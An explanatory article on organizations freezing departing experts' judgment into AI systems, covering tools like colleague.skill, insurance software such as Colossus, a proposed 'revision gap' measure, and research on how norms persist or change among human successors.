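# Value lock-in when organizations freeze departing experts' judgment into models

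## What it means to freeze experts' judgment

Organizations lose knowledge when experienced people leave, and they have long used manuals, apprenticeships and exit interviews to keep some of it. In the 2020s, some began to record how particular employees make decisions, build that record into an artificial intelligence (AI) system, and keep using the system after the employees left. The people whose decisions go into such a system are its expert cohort. Frozen judgment is the cohort's ways of making decisions, stored in a model or in files the model reads, where they stay the same unless someone changes them.

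People who take over a job inherit its habits, but they change those habits as circumstances change or as they notice mistakes. A stored copy of departing experts' judgment stays the same until someone changes it, so it may keep their standards, mistakes and prejudices in force for longer than human successors would have. These may also be replaced sooner, if editing a file proves easier than changing people's minds.

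### The practice in 2026

In one much-discussed case, a gaming and media company in Shandong province, China, built an AI stand-in for a human-resources specialist who had resigned. It used the employee's chat logs, work documents and decision-making habits, according to Caixin's *Chinese Firm Uses Employee Data to Build AI Worker* (2026). The stand-in answers routine staff questions, drafts meeting invitations and produces spreadsheets. The employee had agreed to the copying. In City News Service's *The Employee Quit But Her AI Clone Didn't* (2026), a colleague called the replica "a bit dumb" and fit only for simple instructions. If that description is accurate, the company copied some clerical routines and very little judgment.

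The Chinese fashion for such copies grew up around colleague.skill, a free program that turns a co-worker's messages and documents into instructions for an AI system. Zhou Tianyi, a 24-year-old researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, released it on the code-sharing site GitHub on 30 March 2026. Zhou wanted to preserve a team's institutional memory, according to Caixin's *How AI Is Mining Worker Data to Reshape the Labor Market* (2026). He has also said that the project began as satire on companies that make workers automate themselves, according to Digital Today, citing MIT Technology Review. Caixin reported that the project had nearly 15,000 GitHub stars (a kind of public bookmark) within days, and the count had reached about 18,500 by 28 May. In *COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (2026), the paper describing the software, Zhou, Liu and colleagues treat these figures only as evidence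 of distribution and do not claim that a generated copy is a faithful model of the person.

In slang, Chinese office workers now call the practice "refining" or "distilling" a colleague (The World of Chinese, 2026). Engineers already used "distillation" to mean training a small model to imitate a larger one.

Some employers press staff to write down their procedures and decision methods for AI tools, and some staff resist. Deng Xiaoxian, an AI product manager, answered colleague.skill with an "anti-distillation" program that rewrites a document so that it still looks professional but omits its author's real know-how. Hou (2026), in *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics*, describes a test in which editorial advice to open a feature with a character in a specific scene became advice that openings can take different forms. An organization that captures judgment from unwilling experts may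 preserve similarly vague advice.

Elsewhere the usual term is "digital twin". Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, said in January that companies were already developing twins of high-performing employees, and it expected staff to demand payment for the use of their likeness long after they had left. The technology consultancy Bloor Research offers every new employee a twin. MPA's *Digital twins are coming. Is HR ready?* reports that one analyst at the firm used a twin to manage a phased retirement, and that another's twin covered a maternity leave without a temporary hire. Richard Skellett, the firm's chief analyst, says that his twin is "100 times faster" than he is and that he would hardly ever disagree with its choices. Both are his own estimates, and a person's agreement with their twin is weak evidence that either the person or the twin is right.

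### What a model is and how judgment gets into it

In machine learning, a model is a large mathematical formula that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, which are set during training. A computer runs the model on many examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, get most of their ability from learning to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. After training, the weights normally stay fixed until someone trains the model again.

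Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on chosen examples, such as several thousand old insurance claims paired with what an experienced assessor paid on each. Retrieval and skill files leave the weights unchanged. In retrieval, the system looks up stored documents or past cases and gives them to the model while it answers. A skill file is a written package of instructions, examples and standards that an AI agent (a model equipped to act, for example by opening and editing documents) loads when it does a task. Anthropic introduced the common format for its Claude models in late 2025, and other AI developers, including OpenAI and Microsoft, later adopted it. A departing engineer's skill file might include an instruction to check a program's login controls and its handling of sensitive data before anything less urgent.

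How much of an expert's judgment a model captures depends partly on whether the judgment is written as instructions or trained into the model. Bridgewater Associates, an investment firm, wanted a model to pick out the news stories and financial documents that might matter to its investors. General-purpose models were right only about half the time, and better-written instructions did not fix this. The firm then had its experts help fine-tune a smaller model, which was right about 85 per cent of the time, as Sarah O'Connor recounts in The Straits Times' *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* (2026). Bridgewater's team reasoned that written instructions carry only the intuition an expert can put into words. This is one firm's result on one task, but it matters because nobody can later read through and correct judgment that could not be written down.

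### The case for capture

The simplest argument for freezing experts' judgment into models is that organizations would often have no expert otherwise. More than 30 million Americans will turn 65 within four years, according to Deloitte's *The $9 trillion knowledge exodus*, and average job tenure in the United States has fallen over a decade from 4.6 years to 3.9, so successors have less time to build the same knowledge. Deloitte also cites a survey in which 92 per cent of organizations failed to capture retirees' knowledge consistently, but the figure comes from a press release by eGain, which sells knowledge-management software.

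Deloitte's most striking story also comes from eGain. A European energy utility turned its veteran gas engineers' diagnostic methods into step-by-step guidance for call-centre staff. An agent two weeks into the job followed the steps with a customer who reported a possible leak, and told the customer to leave the house, which exploded shortly afterwards. A seller's success story is weak evidence of how often capture works, but this one does show where freezing judgment does the least harm. Gas behaves as it did when the engineers learned their trade, so their successors would have had little reason to revise the steps.

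Ford, by contrast, rehired 350 veteran engineers after its automated quality systems performed poorly, according to Human Resources Director's *Ford's 'gray beard' rehire is a warning shot for AI-first workforces* (2026). O'Connor says the engineers came back to train those systems.

Capturing experts' judgment in a model can also lighten the workload of people who stay. Experts spend much of their time answering the same questions, and Skellett's colleagues now mostly ask his digital twin instead.

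The argument from consistent treatment has the longest record, because insurers put their assessors' judgment into software decades before language models existed. Colossus, a program for valuing bodily injuries, began in Australia in 1988. It is meant to reproduce what insurers call "round-tabling", in which an insurer's most experienced claims staff meet to agree what an injury is worth (Claims Journal, *When Using Colossus Independent Judgment Is a Must*, 2013). *Low Ball* (Romano and Hunter, 2012) describes how experienced adjusters value hypothetical claims and reach a consensus, which sets the program's starting values. Each of roughly 600 injury codes carries severity points, and each point is worth a sum of money. Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau adopted Colossus to stop its handlers from paying different amounts for similar injuries, according to Insurance Age's *MIB personal injury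 rules will help to temper payouts*.

American regulators who examined the insurer Allstate's use of the program agreed that claims software can bring "increased objectivity and efficiency", but found that Allstate had not updated the values consistently from region to region. CLM reported that the resulting $10 million settlement required Allstate to analyse the values every 12 to 18 months to keep them current. Applying the same values throughout a region helps claimants who would otherwise have had a harsh assessor, but it also means that a wrong or outdated value affects every claimant there.

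### An invented claims department

Suppose an insurance department settles injury claims after car accidents, and its most experienced assessors are about to retire. Before they go, the department interviews them, studies their closed files and writes down 200 rules of thumb. It builds the rules into a model that recommends a payment on each new claim. Younger assessors stay on to approve or change the recommendations.

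The imaginary department's staffing is realistic. Romano and Hunter observe that Colossus allowed insurers to hire less experienced people because the software made many of the decisions. According to Claims Journal's *The Adjuster’s Year Ahead* (2026), a first-year adjuster a decade ago would close 40 simple soft-tissue claims before handling a complex injury, and so learned what a normal claim looks like. The retiring assessors formed their 200 rules that way, but their successors may never handle enough claims unaided to form competing ones.

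An experienced person's second opinion can be very valuable. In a Pennsylvania lawsuit decided in 1999, the program Colossus had first valued a claim at between $11,624 and $13,824, while Allstate's own adjuster valued it at $50,000 to $60,000. A second run of the program, with different inputs, gave a figure close to the adjuster's, and the claim settled for $80,000.

### Norms, errors and biases

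Three things can persist in frozen judgment, and a single rule may contain them all. Suppose one of the department's 200 rules is to treat a neck injury as minor and offer at most $4,000 if the claimant waited more than two weeks to see a doctor.

The rule contains a norm, a standard for what counts as good enough. Here the norm is that $4,000 is fair compensation for a minor neck injury. No measurement can prove it false, but it goes out of date when courts, customers or the insurer come to think that $4,000 is too much or too little.

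An error is a false belief about the world. The assessors believed that a late visit to the doctor means a slight injury. If medical records show that people who wait three weeks are hurt just as badly as people who go at once, the belief was already wrong when the department wrote it down.

A bias systematically favors or disfavors some kinds of case. Suppose that people in rural areas wait longer for an appointment. The rule then underpays them as a group, though the assessors never intended it and no single offer looks unreasonable. Romano and Hunter report a real example, in which some insurers leave out claims that went to a jury when they update Colossus from past settlements. This lowers the amounts the program recommends afterwards, and an adjuster who looks at one claim at a time cannot notice it.

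The distinction between errors, biases and norms matters because they are found and changed in different ways. Evidence about outcomes can expose an error, and a comparison across many cases can expose a bias, but a norm changes only when somebody with authority decides that it should. They also differ in whether an organization wants them to last. A department would not want to keep a false belief about neck injuries, but it might hope that a norm of generous payment outlasts its founders.

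### The revision gap

Zheng Jianan, a product manager whom Hou interviewed, calls a distilled worker "a static snapshot" of someone who keeps learning. The description is fair, but it does not show that anything has become entrenched. Human institutions also keep old rules for decades, sometimes because the rules are good. Whether a model has entrenched its experts' judgment depends on a comparison with successor revision, the changes that the experts' replacements would have made to the same judgments over the same time.

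The revision gap expresses that comparison as a number. It is the share of the original judgments still in force in the model, minus the share that would still be in force among human successors. If M(t) is the first share after t years and H(t) the second, then

G(t) = M(t) − H(t).

The gap can range from −1 to 1. Invented figures for the claims department, five years after the assessors retire, illustrate how it can vary.

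| Situation | Original rules in force in the model | Original rules successors would still follow | Revision gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model rarely updated, practice changing fast | 190 of 200 | 130 of 200 | 0.30 |
| Model rarely updated, practice stable | 190 of 200 | 186 of 200 | 0.02 |
| Model updated often, successors set in their ways | 120 of 200 | 170 of 200 | −0.25 |

The rarely updated model keeps 190 rules whether practice is stable or changing. Where practice is stable, human assessors would have kept almost all the same rules. The model has held the department back only where practice is changing fast, by keeping 60 rules that assessors would not have kept.

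A negative gap is a serious possibility. The human-resources consultant Josh Bersin writes in *Digital Twins, Digital Employees, And Agents Everywhere* (2024) that a large insurer had already built digital twins for claims processing, and that such an agent learns changed rules and limits "in only seconds". A department of human assessors might need months of retraining, and some would quietly carry on as before. But Bersin is describing changes that a manager has already decided to make. This leaves open who will notice that a rule needs changing once the people who used to notice have retired.

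An organization can only estimate H(t), because it describes something that did not happen. The organization can't measure it directly by watching the younger assessors, since they work beside the model and may pick up its habits. A plain count also gives every rule equal weight, although one rule may decide half of all claims and another may apply twice a year. A department might reasonably weight each rule by the number of claims it affects.

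A positive revision gap also doesn't mean that the model is worse than the successors would have been, because people sometimes revise their values for the worse. Romano and Hunter quote a presentation in which the consulting firm McKinsey proposed changes to Allstate's handling of injury claims and summarized them as "Allstate gains, others must lose". A model that kept applying older, more generous values through such a change would have shown a large revision gap, but claimants would have preferred it.

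Value lock-in is a state in which one set of values stays dominant for a very long time and becomes very hard to change. This is a far stronger condition than a positive gap. The claims department with a gap of 0.30 is far from lock-in as long as a manager can rewrite the rules, a court can reject them and a rival insurer can follow different ones. Part of its gap may also consist of mistakes about medicine, which are not values.

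## How judgment gets into a model and how easily each form can be changed

The form in which an organization stores its experts' judgment limits how fast anyone can revise it, because a manager has to find a rule before changing it. If the hypothetical claims department keeps its 200 rules in a text file, a manager can search for "neck" and change $4,000 to $6,000 in a minute. If the department instead trained a model on thirty years of closed claims, the model would have no line about necks, and the manager would have to notice from its recommendations that it follows such a rule at all. Even an editable file can go unrevised for a decade if nobody has the job of reading it.

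### From a colleague's messages to a skill file

COLLEAGUE.SKILL, the program behind the Chinese trend of copying co-workers, produces text files that people can read and edit. According to Zhou and colleagues, a user names the co-worker, can add a short profile, and supplies "traces" of the co-worker's work, such as chat logs, emails, design documents and comments on other people's code. The program can collect these from Slack, from the Chinese workplace platforms Feishu and DingTalk, or from an exported WeChat history. It converts them to a common format and stores them in a local folder.

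A language model then processes the material in two tracks. The capability track covers how the colleague does the job, including their procedures, technical standards, criteria for reviewing work, rules of thumb and lessons from past projects. The behaviour track covers how they express themselves and deal with other people. The program writes each track to its own file and combines both into the skill file that an AI agent loads. An organization can also load the capability track alone to use a colleague's review standards without imitating their manner.

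The two tracks are hard to separate in practice. One of the paper's examples of feedback on a copy is "she would push back here". Whether a reviewer pushes back on a rushed software release may depend on her temperament or on how much testing she thinks is enough, but the program has to file the remark under one track or the other.

Feedback about expert work becomes a patch, a new passage for the capability file. The patch replaces any existing section with the same heading; otherwise the program adds it as a new section. Feedback about behaviour becomes a short record of the scene, the wrong response and the correct one. In both cases the program archives the current version before applying the change, then raises the version number and regenerates the combined file. Users can list the archived versions and roll back to any of them.

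The rule about headings could cause trouble in a long-lived file. Suppose the claims department's file gives a limit in a section called "Neck injuries", and a younger assessor's correction to that limit arrives under the heading "Late treatment". The program would keep both sections, and an agent that loads the file might apply either limit. Somebody has to read the whole file from time to time to catch such contradictions.

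Copies also make a skill harder to correct. Users can install the same skill in several AI agents or publish it in a public gallery, which listed 215 skills in late May 2026. Correcting the original does not help someone who still uses an older copy.

### Correcting towards the person

The paper's other example of feedback is "he would not say that". Like the remark about pushing back, it compares the copy with a person. If a colleague is right about what the person would have said, the correction makes the copy more faithful, but it doesn't show whether the person's judgment was sound or still is.

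Suppose the claims model offers $6,000 to someone who waited three weeks to see a doctor about a neck injury. A younger assessor remembers a retired colleague, Ruth, and correctly notes that she would have offered $4,000. The program records this as a correction and raises the version number, but the change introduces an underpayment that the model was not making. A long log of such corrections would look like careful maintenance, although each one pulls the model back towards the standards in use when Ruth left.

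Feedback of this kind can widen the revision gap. A human successor to Ruth would eventually have formed their own view of neck injuries, but the younger assessor has supplied only what they remember of Ruth's. That memory fades, and new staff who never met Ruth have no memory of her view to draw on.

The software also allows a better kind of correction. A user could type that courts now award $6,000 for such injuries, and the program would turn that into a patch too. But the file would then attribute to Ruth a standard she never held. Zhou and colleagues warn that corrections can carry the editor's own bias and make disputed evidence look more settled than it is. An organization could reduce both problems by requiring every correction to state whether it restores what the expert did or departs from it, and why.

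Zhou and colleagues report no test of task performance and say they do not claim that a generated skill improves anyone's work. The studies they call for include one of whether a copied reviewer catches the same problems as the original. That study would show whether capture works, but it too would measure fidelity to the expert, so a copy that missed exactly the faults its expert missed would get a perfect score.

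### From a log entry to a successor's weights

Many organizations capture judgment unintentionally, when staff correct an AI assistant during their work and the system stores the corrections. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for tracing what happens to those corrections. The paper focuses on fairness to the departing worker, who loses access to methods that the employer goes on using. The framework is also useful for studying entrenchment, because a successor who wants to revise a judgment, much like a worker who wants to withdraw one, has to find it and separate it from everything around it.

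Judgment can sit in two places, the context layer and the parameter layer. The context layer contains whatever the system can supply to a model while the model runs, including instructions, skill files, stored documents, notes from earlier sessions and logs. People can often read this material and delete it item by item. The parameter layer contains weights and other trained components, where one person's contribution is no longer a separate item.

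Judgment moves within and between these layers through four kinds of transformation. Replicative transformations copy material without changing its content, such as by splitting a manual into passages and indexing them. The copies may become too numerous to trace. Derivative transformations interpret or condense material, as when a model summarizes a year of chats, and they can mix one person's judgment with a client's circumstances or the model's own guesses. A COLLEAGUE.SKILL file is therefore a derivative, however readable it is. Parametric transformations train the material into a model's weights. Propagative transformations transfer an existing capability to another model, for instance by training a new model on an older one's answers.

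Ekelhart and colleagues follow one decision through all four forms. A customer-support worker rejects an assistant's draft reply and instead grants the customer an approved hardship exception. Ekelhart and colleagues don't specify the details, so suppose the worker waives a late fee for someone who has lost a job, and three years later the company decides to offer payment plans instead of waivers. How hard it is to reverse the old practice depends on which of the four forms the worker's decision has reached.

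The interaction log stores the draft, the worker's reply and the worker's name. A support manager with access to the log can find an entry, see who made the decision and delete the entry.

A quality team reviews the exchange and adds it to a collection of model answers as an **approved example**, which the team can later withdraw or rewrite. Ekelhart and colleagues class adding the example as derivative in their text and as replicative in a diagram caption. The right label depends on whether the team copied the exchange or rewrote it. An exact copy still shows that the customer had lost a job. If the team rewrote it as general advice to be flexible with people in difficulty, a later reader may not connect it with late fees.

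**The search index.** The company converts the example into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so the assistant can find it when a similar case arrives. The engineer who runs the index can remove the entry. If the quality team deletes the example only from its own folder, the assistant may keep retrieving the indexed copy.

Engineers make a preference pair by labeling the rejected draft as the worse answer and the worker's reply as the better one. They can remove the pair before training starts, as long as a record links it to the original exchange.

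**The adapter.** Engineers train an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a larger model, on many such pairs. They cannot remove the waiver alone, and detaching the adapter also removes everything else the assistant learned from it. Retraining without the pair is expensive and possible only if the company kept the rest of the training data. Methods for making a model unlearn one item can damage its other abilities, and engineers struggle to verify that they worked. A manager could still discover the habit by giving the assistant an invented hardship case.

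**The successor assistant.** The company builds the adapter into its next assistant. Deleting the log entry, the example and the pair does not change what that assistant does. Unless someone recorded how one model led to the next, its maintainers may not know that a worker made this decision, in which case they can't ask whether the reasons still hold.

Privacy rules can make this worse. Ekelhart and colleagues point out that a rule to delete logs after ninety days has little effect on a model that engineers tuned on those logs in the second week. Once the company deletes the logs, a successor inherits the model's habit without the record of where it came from.

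Their remedy is to record each judgment's origin when it enters the system and at every later step. The minimum record covers the contributor, the source, where the item is stored, its purpose, its confidentiality, each transformation and any later model built from it. To revise a judgment, a company would also want the reason for the decision. A successor who reads that the worker waived the fee because payment plans did not yet exist can see that the exception no longer applies.

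The framework is a conceptual argument, and Ekelhart and colleagues did not test how well any of these removals work. It may also make revision look harder than it is, because a company can change what a model does without finding the original contribution. Once managers decide to end the waiver, they can add a written instruction to the assistant or train it on new examples. Being unable to trace the waiver to its source does the most harm when nobody has noticed that the assistant grants it, or when nobody remembers why.

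### When top performers' habits spread to everyone

The clearest evidence that a model can pass skilled workers' habits to their colleagues comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2024) studied 5,172 support agents at a large company that introduced an AI assistant in stages, which let them compare agents who had the assistant with agents who did not yet have it. According to Ekelhart and colleagues, the developers had trained the assistant on successful workers' conversations.

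Agents with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality. The most experienced and most skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. In an earlier version of the study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the average gain at 14 per cent and the gain for novices at 34 per cent.

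Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant spread the abler workers' practices to everyone else, though in the earlier version they called the evidence for this only suggestive. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), summarizing the research, writes that low-skill agents began to communicate more like high-skill ones, and that the gains persisted when the assistant was unavailable. This persistence helps with training, but it also means that an organization can't always undo capture by switching the model off, because staff may by then have adopted the copied habits.

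The assistant may also reduce the variety of methods from which a better one could emerge, because new agents start with the top performers' approach. This is an inference, since the study measured speed and quality but did not examine whether agents' methods became more alike over the years.

The decline in quality among the best agents is small but important, because they are the most likely to notice when an accepted method has stopped working. *Generative AI at Work* does not establish why it happened. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a later field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, found evidence of one possible reason, which is that AI assistance can disrupt top performers' established ways of working. If so, the interruptions take away some of the experts' advantage even if the suggestions are sound.

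Some companies copy a single person. Engineers at Vercel, a cloud-computing company, shadowed its best salesperson for six weeks, documented every step and built an agent that screens incoming messages, identifies promising customers and drafts replies. The company then cut the ten-person team to one human and the agent, according to HR Reporter's *Training AI on top performers creates ‘perverse incentive structure’*. Charlie Hannigan, a business-school academic, told the magazine that the best performer overall may be worse than lower-ranked colleagues at some secondary part of the job. In a team of ten, a colleague who handles that part better still uses their own method, and others can learn it. Once the agent has replaced the team, the weakness affects every customer, and there is no colleague to compare the agent with.

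### What experts leave out

Hannigan also worries about incentives, since people who do their job well may be training their own replacement. Danielle Li, one of the economists behind the customer-support study, tested how workers react to that prospect in a survey experiment with Zoë Cullen and Shengwu Li. They recruited 971 people through an online survey platform. Half watched a video explaining that developers can train AI systems on records of people's work, including the participants' own survey answers. The other half watched a similar video that did not mention AI training. The researchers then offered each participant $10 for their past survey data. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, 41 per cent of those who had learned about AI training refused, compared with 25 per cent of the others.

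Survey answers are not professional expertise, but the workers also reported that they could control how much of their knowledge their employers saw, for example by documenting less or talking outside monitored channels. If someone moves a conversation from Slack to the corridor, an engineer would not notice that anything was missing.

Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, came closer to the real decision. They gave 61 full-time professionals in human resources, marketing, sales or management a simulated task from their own field. A salesperson, for instance, had to negotiate a contract renewal with a customer who wanted a bigger discount than the salesperson could approve. Participants wrote down what they would do, explained their reasoning and answered questions from two simulated co-workers. A language model condensed this into a list of knowledge points,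 which the participants could edit. The researchers then asked each participant whether an organization could keep the material for reuse, either by human professionals or by AI systems, chosen at random. Of the 31 asked about human professionals, 30 agreed, as did 23 of the 30 asked about AI systems.

Only seven people refused in one group and one in the other, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger than 20 percentage points. The participants were also free to refuse, which employees may not be, and taking part in a paid study may have made them more willing to share. Still, their explanations fit the economists' account. Five people in the AI group mentioned that they might be replaced, compared with one in the other group, and the AI group expected to lose more of the influence that comes with expertise by sharing.

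Among those who agreed to AI reuse, 87 per cent released their finished work and 87 per cent their written reasoning, but only 65 per cent released their conversations. The difference could be due to chance, and people who shared with human professionals showed a similar pattern. One participant called conversations "more unpredictable and less controlled" than considered written work. If the pattern is real, a system built from volunteered material will contain more of experts' prepared explanations and less of their answers when a colleague presses them about an awkward case.

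Some workers go further than the withholding that Song and colleagues measured and hand over material they have deliberately emptied. *Anti-distill Skill*, by the pseudonymous developer kokimemo, presents a program for doing this, similar to the product manager Deng Xiaoxian's anti-distillation tool. The program takes a finished skill file, rates how replaceable each section would make its author, and swaps the valuable parts for "technically correct yet utterly useless professional jargon". It produces a sanitized file for the company and a private backup for the author. The mildest of its three settings keeps about 80 per cent of the core knowledge and is meant for companies that review submissions thoroughly. The most severe keeps about 40 per cent and is meant for companies that check only that a file has arrived. The developer gives these percentages without any test to support them.

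Omissions of this kind can leave a model with judgment that is older and cruder than the experts' own. Suppose the claims assessors stopped applying the two-week rule to rural claimants years ago, because they knew how long people there wait for an appointment. They never changed the manual, and a resentful assessor does not mention the exception in the interview. The model then applies the manual's rule to everyone. Feedback about fidelity would help here, since a colleague who remembers that Ruth never used the rule against a farmer forty miles from a clinic would be correcting a real mistake. When an organization measures the revision gap, it should also treat the judgments the experts followed as the original ones, which may differ from those in the file.

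Experts might leave a fuller record of their judgment if they were offered better terms. Participants in the study by Song and colleagues expected to be more willing to share with AI if they received credit and could review, correct, restrict or withdraw their contribution afterwards. One wanted to be notified whenever someone used it, to correct outdated information. An organization that agreed to this would keep someone who can revise the judgment and knows the reasons behind it. However, these rights might also let a retired expert defend an old standard against successors who want to change it.

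Song and colleagues note that Cullen and co-authors have also used a field experiment to examine how career incentives affect what workers provide for AI training. *Creating AI Coworkers* (Cullen and Perez-Truglia, 2026), a trial registered in July, addresses the same issue at a large consulting firm. The firm is inviting about 5,000 employees, in roughly 300 teams, to build AI agents from their own knowledge. In a randomly chosen half of the teams, employees who build agents can earn recognition, career advancement and intellectual property they can take with them if they leave. The trial runs until July 2027, and its main outcome is whether people sign up. The researchers also plan to measure how much time and data employees put in, which would be some evidence of effort, but neither measure would show whether someone had left out the exceptions that matter.

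### Comparing the four forms

An organization may have to choose between a fuller copy of its experts' judgment and a copy it can easily edit. Bridgewater, the investment firm, got the fuller copy by fine-tuning a model, but nobody can read the judgment stored in it. The comparison below applies the framework of Ekelhart and colleagues to four common forms of capture. "Distillation" here means training one model to imitate another. The entries describe what is likely given each form's design, and experiments might show that some judgments are easier or harder to remove than the entries suggest.

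| Form | Inspection | Correction | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill file | Anyone with access can read the rules, but may not learn whose judgment they were or what the reasons were. | Edit the text and check for older passages that contradict it. Its effect may change if the supplier replaces the underlying model. | Delete the file and every installed or shared copy. |
| Retrieval | People can open each stored case, but it is harder to predict which cases the system will pick for a new question. | Replace the case or add a note to it, then update the search index. | Delete the case along with its indexed and cached copies, which requires a record of where they are. |
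| Fine-tuning | Nobody can read the judgment in the weights. People can test the model's answers and read the training examples, if the organization kept them. | Train the model again on new examples, or add a written instruction to counteract the habit. | Detach an adapter as a whole, or retrain without the unwanted examples. Engineers have no reliable way to take out one person's contribution. |
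| Distillation | People can test the new model's answers, but its builders may never have seen the experts' original examples. | Correct the new model directly, because changes to the older one do not reach it. | Retrain the new model. Deleting the original examples, or even the older model, leaves the habit in place. |

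## Estimating how fast human successors would have revised the judgment

H(t) is the share of the original judgments that human successors would still follow. An organization can estimate it from how often staff leave, how readily newcomers drop the rules they inherit, and how often people change their minds while they stay in the job. Experiments, opinion surveys and records of scientific careers give some idea of these rates, although none of this evidence comes from the rules of a working department.

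### Norms that outlive the people who started them

Jacobs and Campbell (1961) studied inherited norms with a visual illusion. A stationary point of light in a dark room appears to move, and people asked how far it moves tend to follow what others in the room say. The researchers filled groups mostly with stooges who gave exaggerated estimates aloud, then replaced members one at a time with new participants. After the last stooge had left, the exaggeration survived about four or five more replacements before estimates returned to normal. Caldwell and Eve (2014), in *Persistence of Contrasting Traditions in Cultural Evolution*, quote Jacobs and Campbell's conclusion that social influence alone could not sustain an arbitrary tradition against "continuous spontaneous innovation in a natural direction".

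An office rule carries more authority than a stranger's guess. When Zucker (1977) repeated the experiment with instructions that stressed membership of an organization, participants passed on the arbitrary norm more faithfully. Zucker's 1987 review gives two features that make a practice institutional. People treat it as a rule that exists outside any of them, and it is part of formal structures that do not depend on particular individuals. In the invented claims department, the $4,000 limit on minor neck injuries has both features even without a model, because it is in the manual and does not belong to any one assessor. Human successors might therefore keep it much longer than the laboratory groups kept their exaggeration, which would narrow the revision gap.

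How long a norm lasts also depends on whether people can see what they lose by following it. In *Cultural evolution in laboratory microsocieties*, Baum, Richerson and colleagues had groups of four students choose together between two kinds of word puzzle. A red puzzle paid each member 10 cents. A blue one paid 25 cents, but the group then had to wait one, two or three minutes, depending on the session. Every twelve minutes a newcomer replaced the longest-serving member, for 10 to 15 generations. Members told newcomers how to choose, sometimes accurately and sometimes with what the researchers classed as "mythology".

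A puzzle took about a minute, so with a three-minute wait, solving red puzzles earned roughly 60 per cent more per minute than solving blue ones. All six groups in that condition strongly preferred red by the fourth generation. With a two-minute wait, red's advantage was only about 20 per cent. The groups mostly chose red, but two later shifted heavily towards blue. With a one-minute wait, blue was better by about 25 per cent, but the groups preferred it only weakly and kept changing their minds.

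Caldwell and Eve tested the effect of uncertainty more directly. They asked people to build the tallest tower they could from uncooked spaghetti and modelling clay, and paid them by height. People built in chains of five, and each first saw photographs of the previous two towers. The experimenter made the starting towers, with a square base in half the chains and a tripod in the others. In some chains, the builders believed their towers would have to survive a stability test before anyone measured them, although no test took place. The third to fifth builders in those chains never saw the starting towers, but their own towers still shared recognizable features with them. In the other chains, the later towers resembled their starting design no more than would be expected by chance.

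Much claims work gives assessors little feedback on whether their judgments were right. An assessor who offers $4,000 for a neck injury seldom learns whether the neck recovered, because the settlement closes the file. Successors would probably keep such a rule, so a model that also kept it would differ little or not at all from them, even if the rule were wrong. But if a rule of thumb about which repair garages overcharge were wrong, invoices would contradict it within months. Successors would drop it, and a model that kept applying it would fall behind them.

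### Whether people change their minds or make way for others

Staff turnover matters most if people rarely revise their views while they stay in the job. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, tested how often American adults revise their views, using 183 measures of attitudes and behaviour from the General Social Survey. The same people answered the same questions three times at two-year intervals between 2006 and 2014.

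The method relies on the third answer. Someone who has changed their mind for good should repeat the new answer the third time. Someone with a settled view may waver or misread the question once, but their third answer is as likely to match the first as the second. For example, 2,259 people answered all three times whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Between the first and second interviews, 257 of them switched. If all these changes were temporary, about 129 people would have repeated the new answer at the third interview, and 147 did. That leaves about 18 people, less than 1 per cent of the sample, who seem to have changed their minds for good.

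About 40 per cent of the measures showed no lasting change. For most of the others, the share of people who changed was below 1 per cent, and it never exceeded 5 per cent. Where age made a difference, lasting change was usually more common among people aged 30 or under. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that public opinion shifts mainly because younger people with different views replace older ones.

Gay rights were an exception, with all six questions showing lasting change, which Kiley and Vaisey attribute to the intense public attention the issue received. Opinion on legalizing marijuana also changed a lot in those years, but mostly because younger generations replaced older ones. Changes in behaviour were more likely to last than changes in private opinion, partly because other people help to maintain them. Someone who starts going to church makes friends there, which makes it easier to keep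 going. In a claims department, a new form or a supervisor's check could similarly help a revised rule last.

Researchers mostly agree that lasting change is rare in adulthood, according to *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*. But *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) points out that the evidence for stability comes from surveys that followed people for short periods. Longer-running surveys have found changes in attitudes and values after major life transitions.

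Another reason not to apply the survey figures directly to a workplace is that Kiley and Vaisey's method sets aside any shift that moves everybody in the same direction at once. A court ruling or an instruction from head office can produce that kind of shift, whereas no comparable authority tells citizens what to think about abortion. The survey results are therefore a better guide to standards that assessors hold privately, such as how much sympathy a late claimant deserves, than to rules that a manager can change by memo.

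### When a leading expert goes

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin examined a related claim in the life sciences (*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, 2019). They identified 452 eminent researchers who died while still active, at a median age of 61, and the 3,076 narrow subfields in which those researchers had recently published. They compared publications in those subfields with publications in similar subfields whose eminent researchers had lived.

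After a star's death, papers by the star's collaborators fell by 20.7 per cent relative to the comparison subfields, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent. The rise grew over time and offset the collaborators' decline within five years. It came mostly from scientists who had done little or no work in the subfield before. They tended to draw on more recent science and were less likely to cite the star. The increase was largest among highly cited work, at about 38 per cent for papers in the top 1 per cent by citations.

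The stars had not kept outsiders away through formal power. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that judge grant applications to the main American funding agency, and three others edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leading figure. Outsiders mostly entered fields that had lost an especially accomplished star. Fewer seemed to arrive where the star's collaborators formed a close group or controlled access to funding and journals.

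The newcomers worked on the same central topics and added new approaches without overturning their fields, often leaving the old approaches in place. These results do not show that older scientists clung to mistakes. Azoulay and colleagues note that earlier research gave little support to the idea that established scientists accept revolutionary theories more slowly than novices do.

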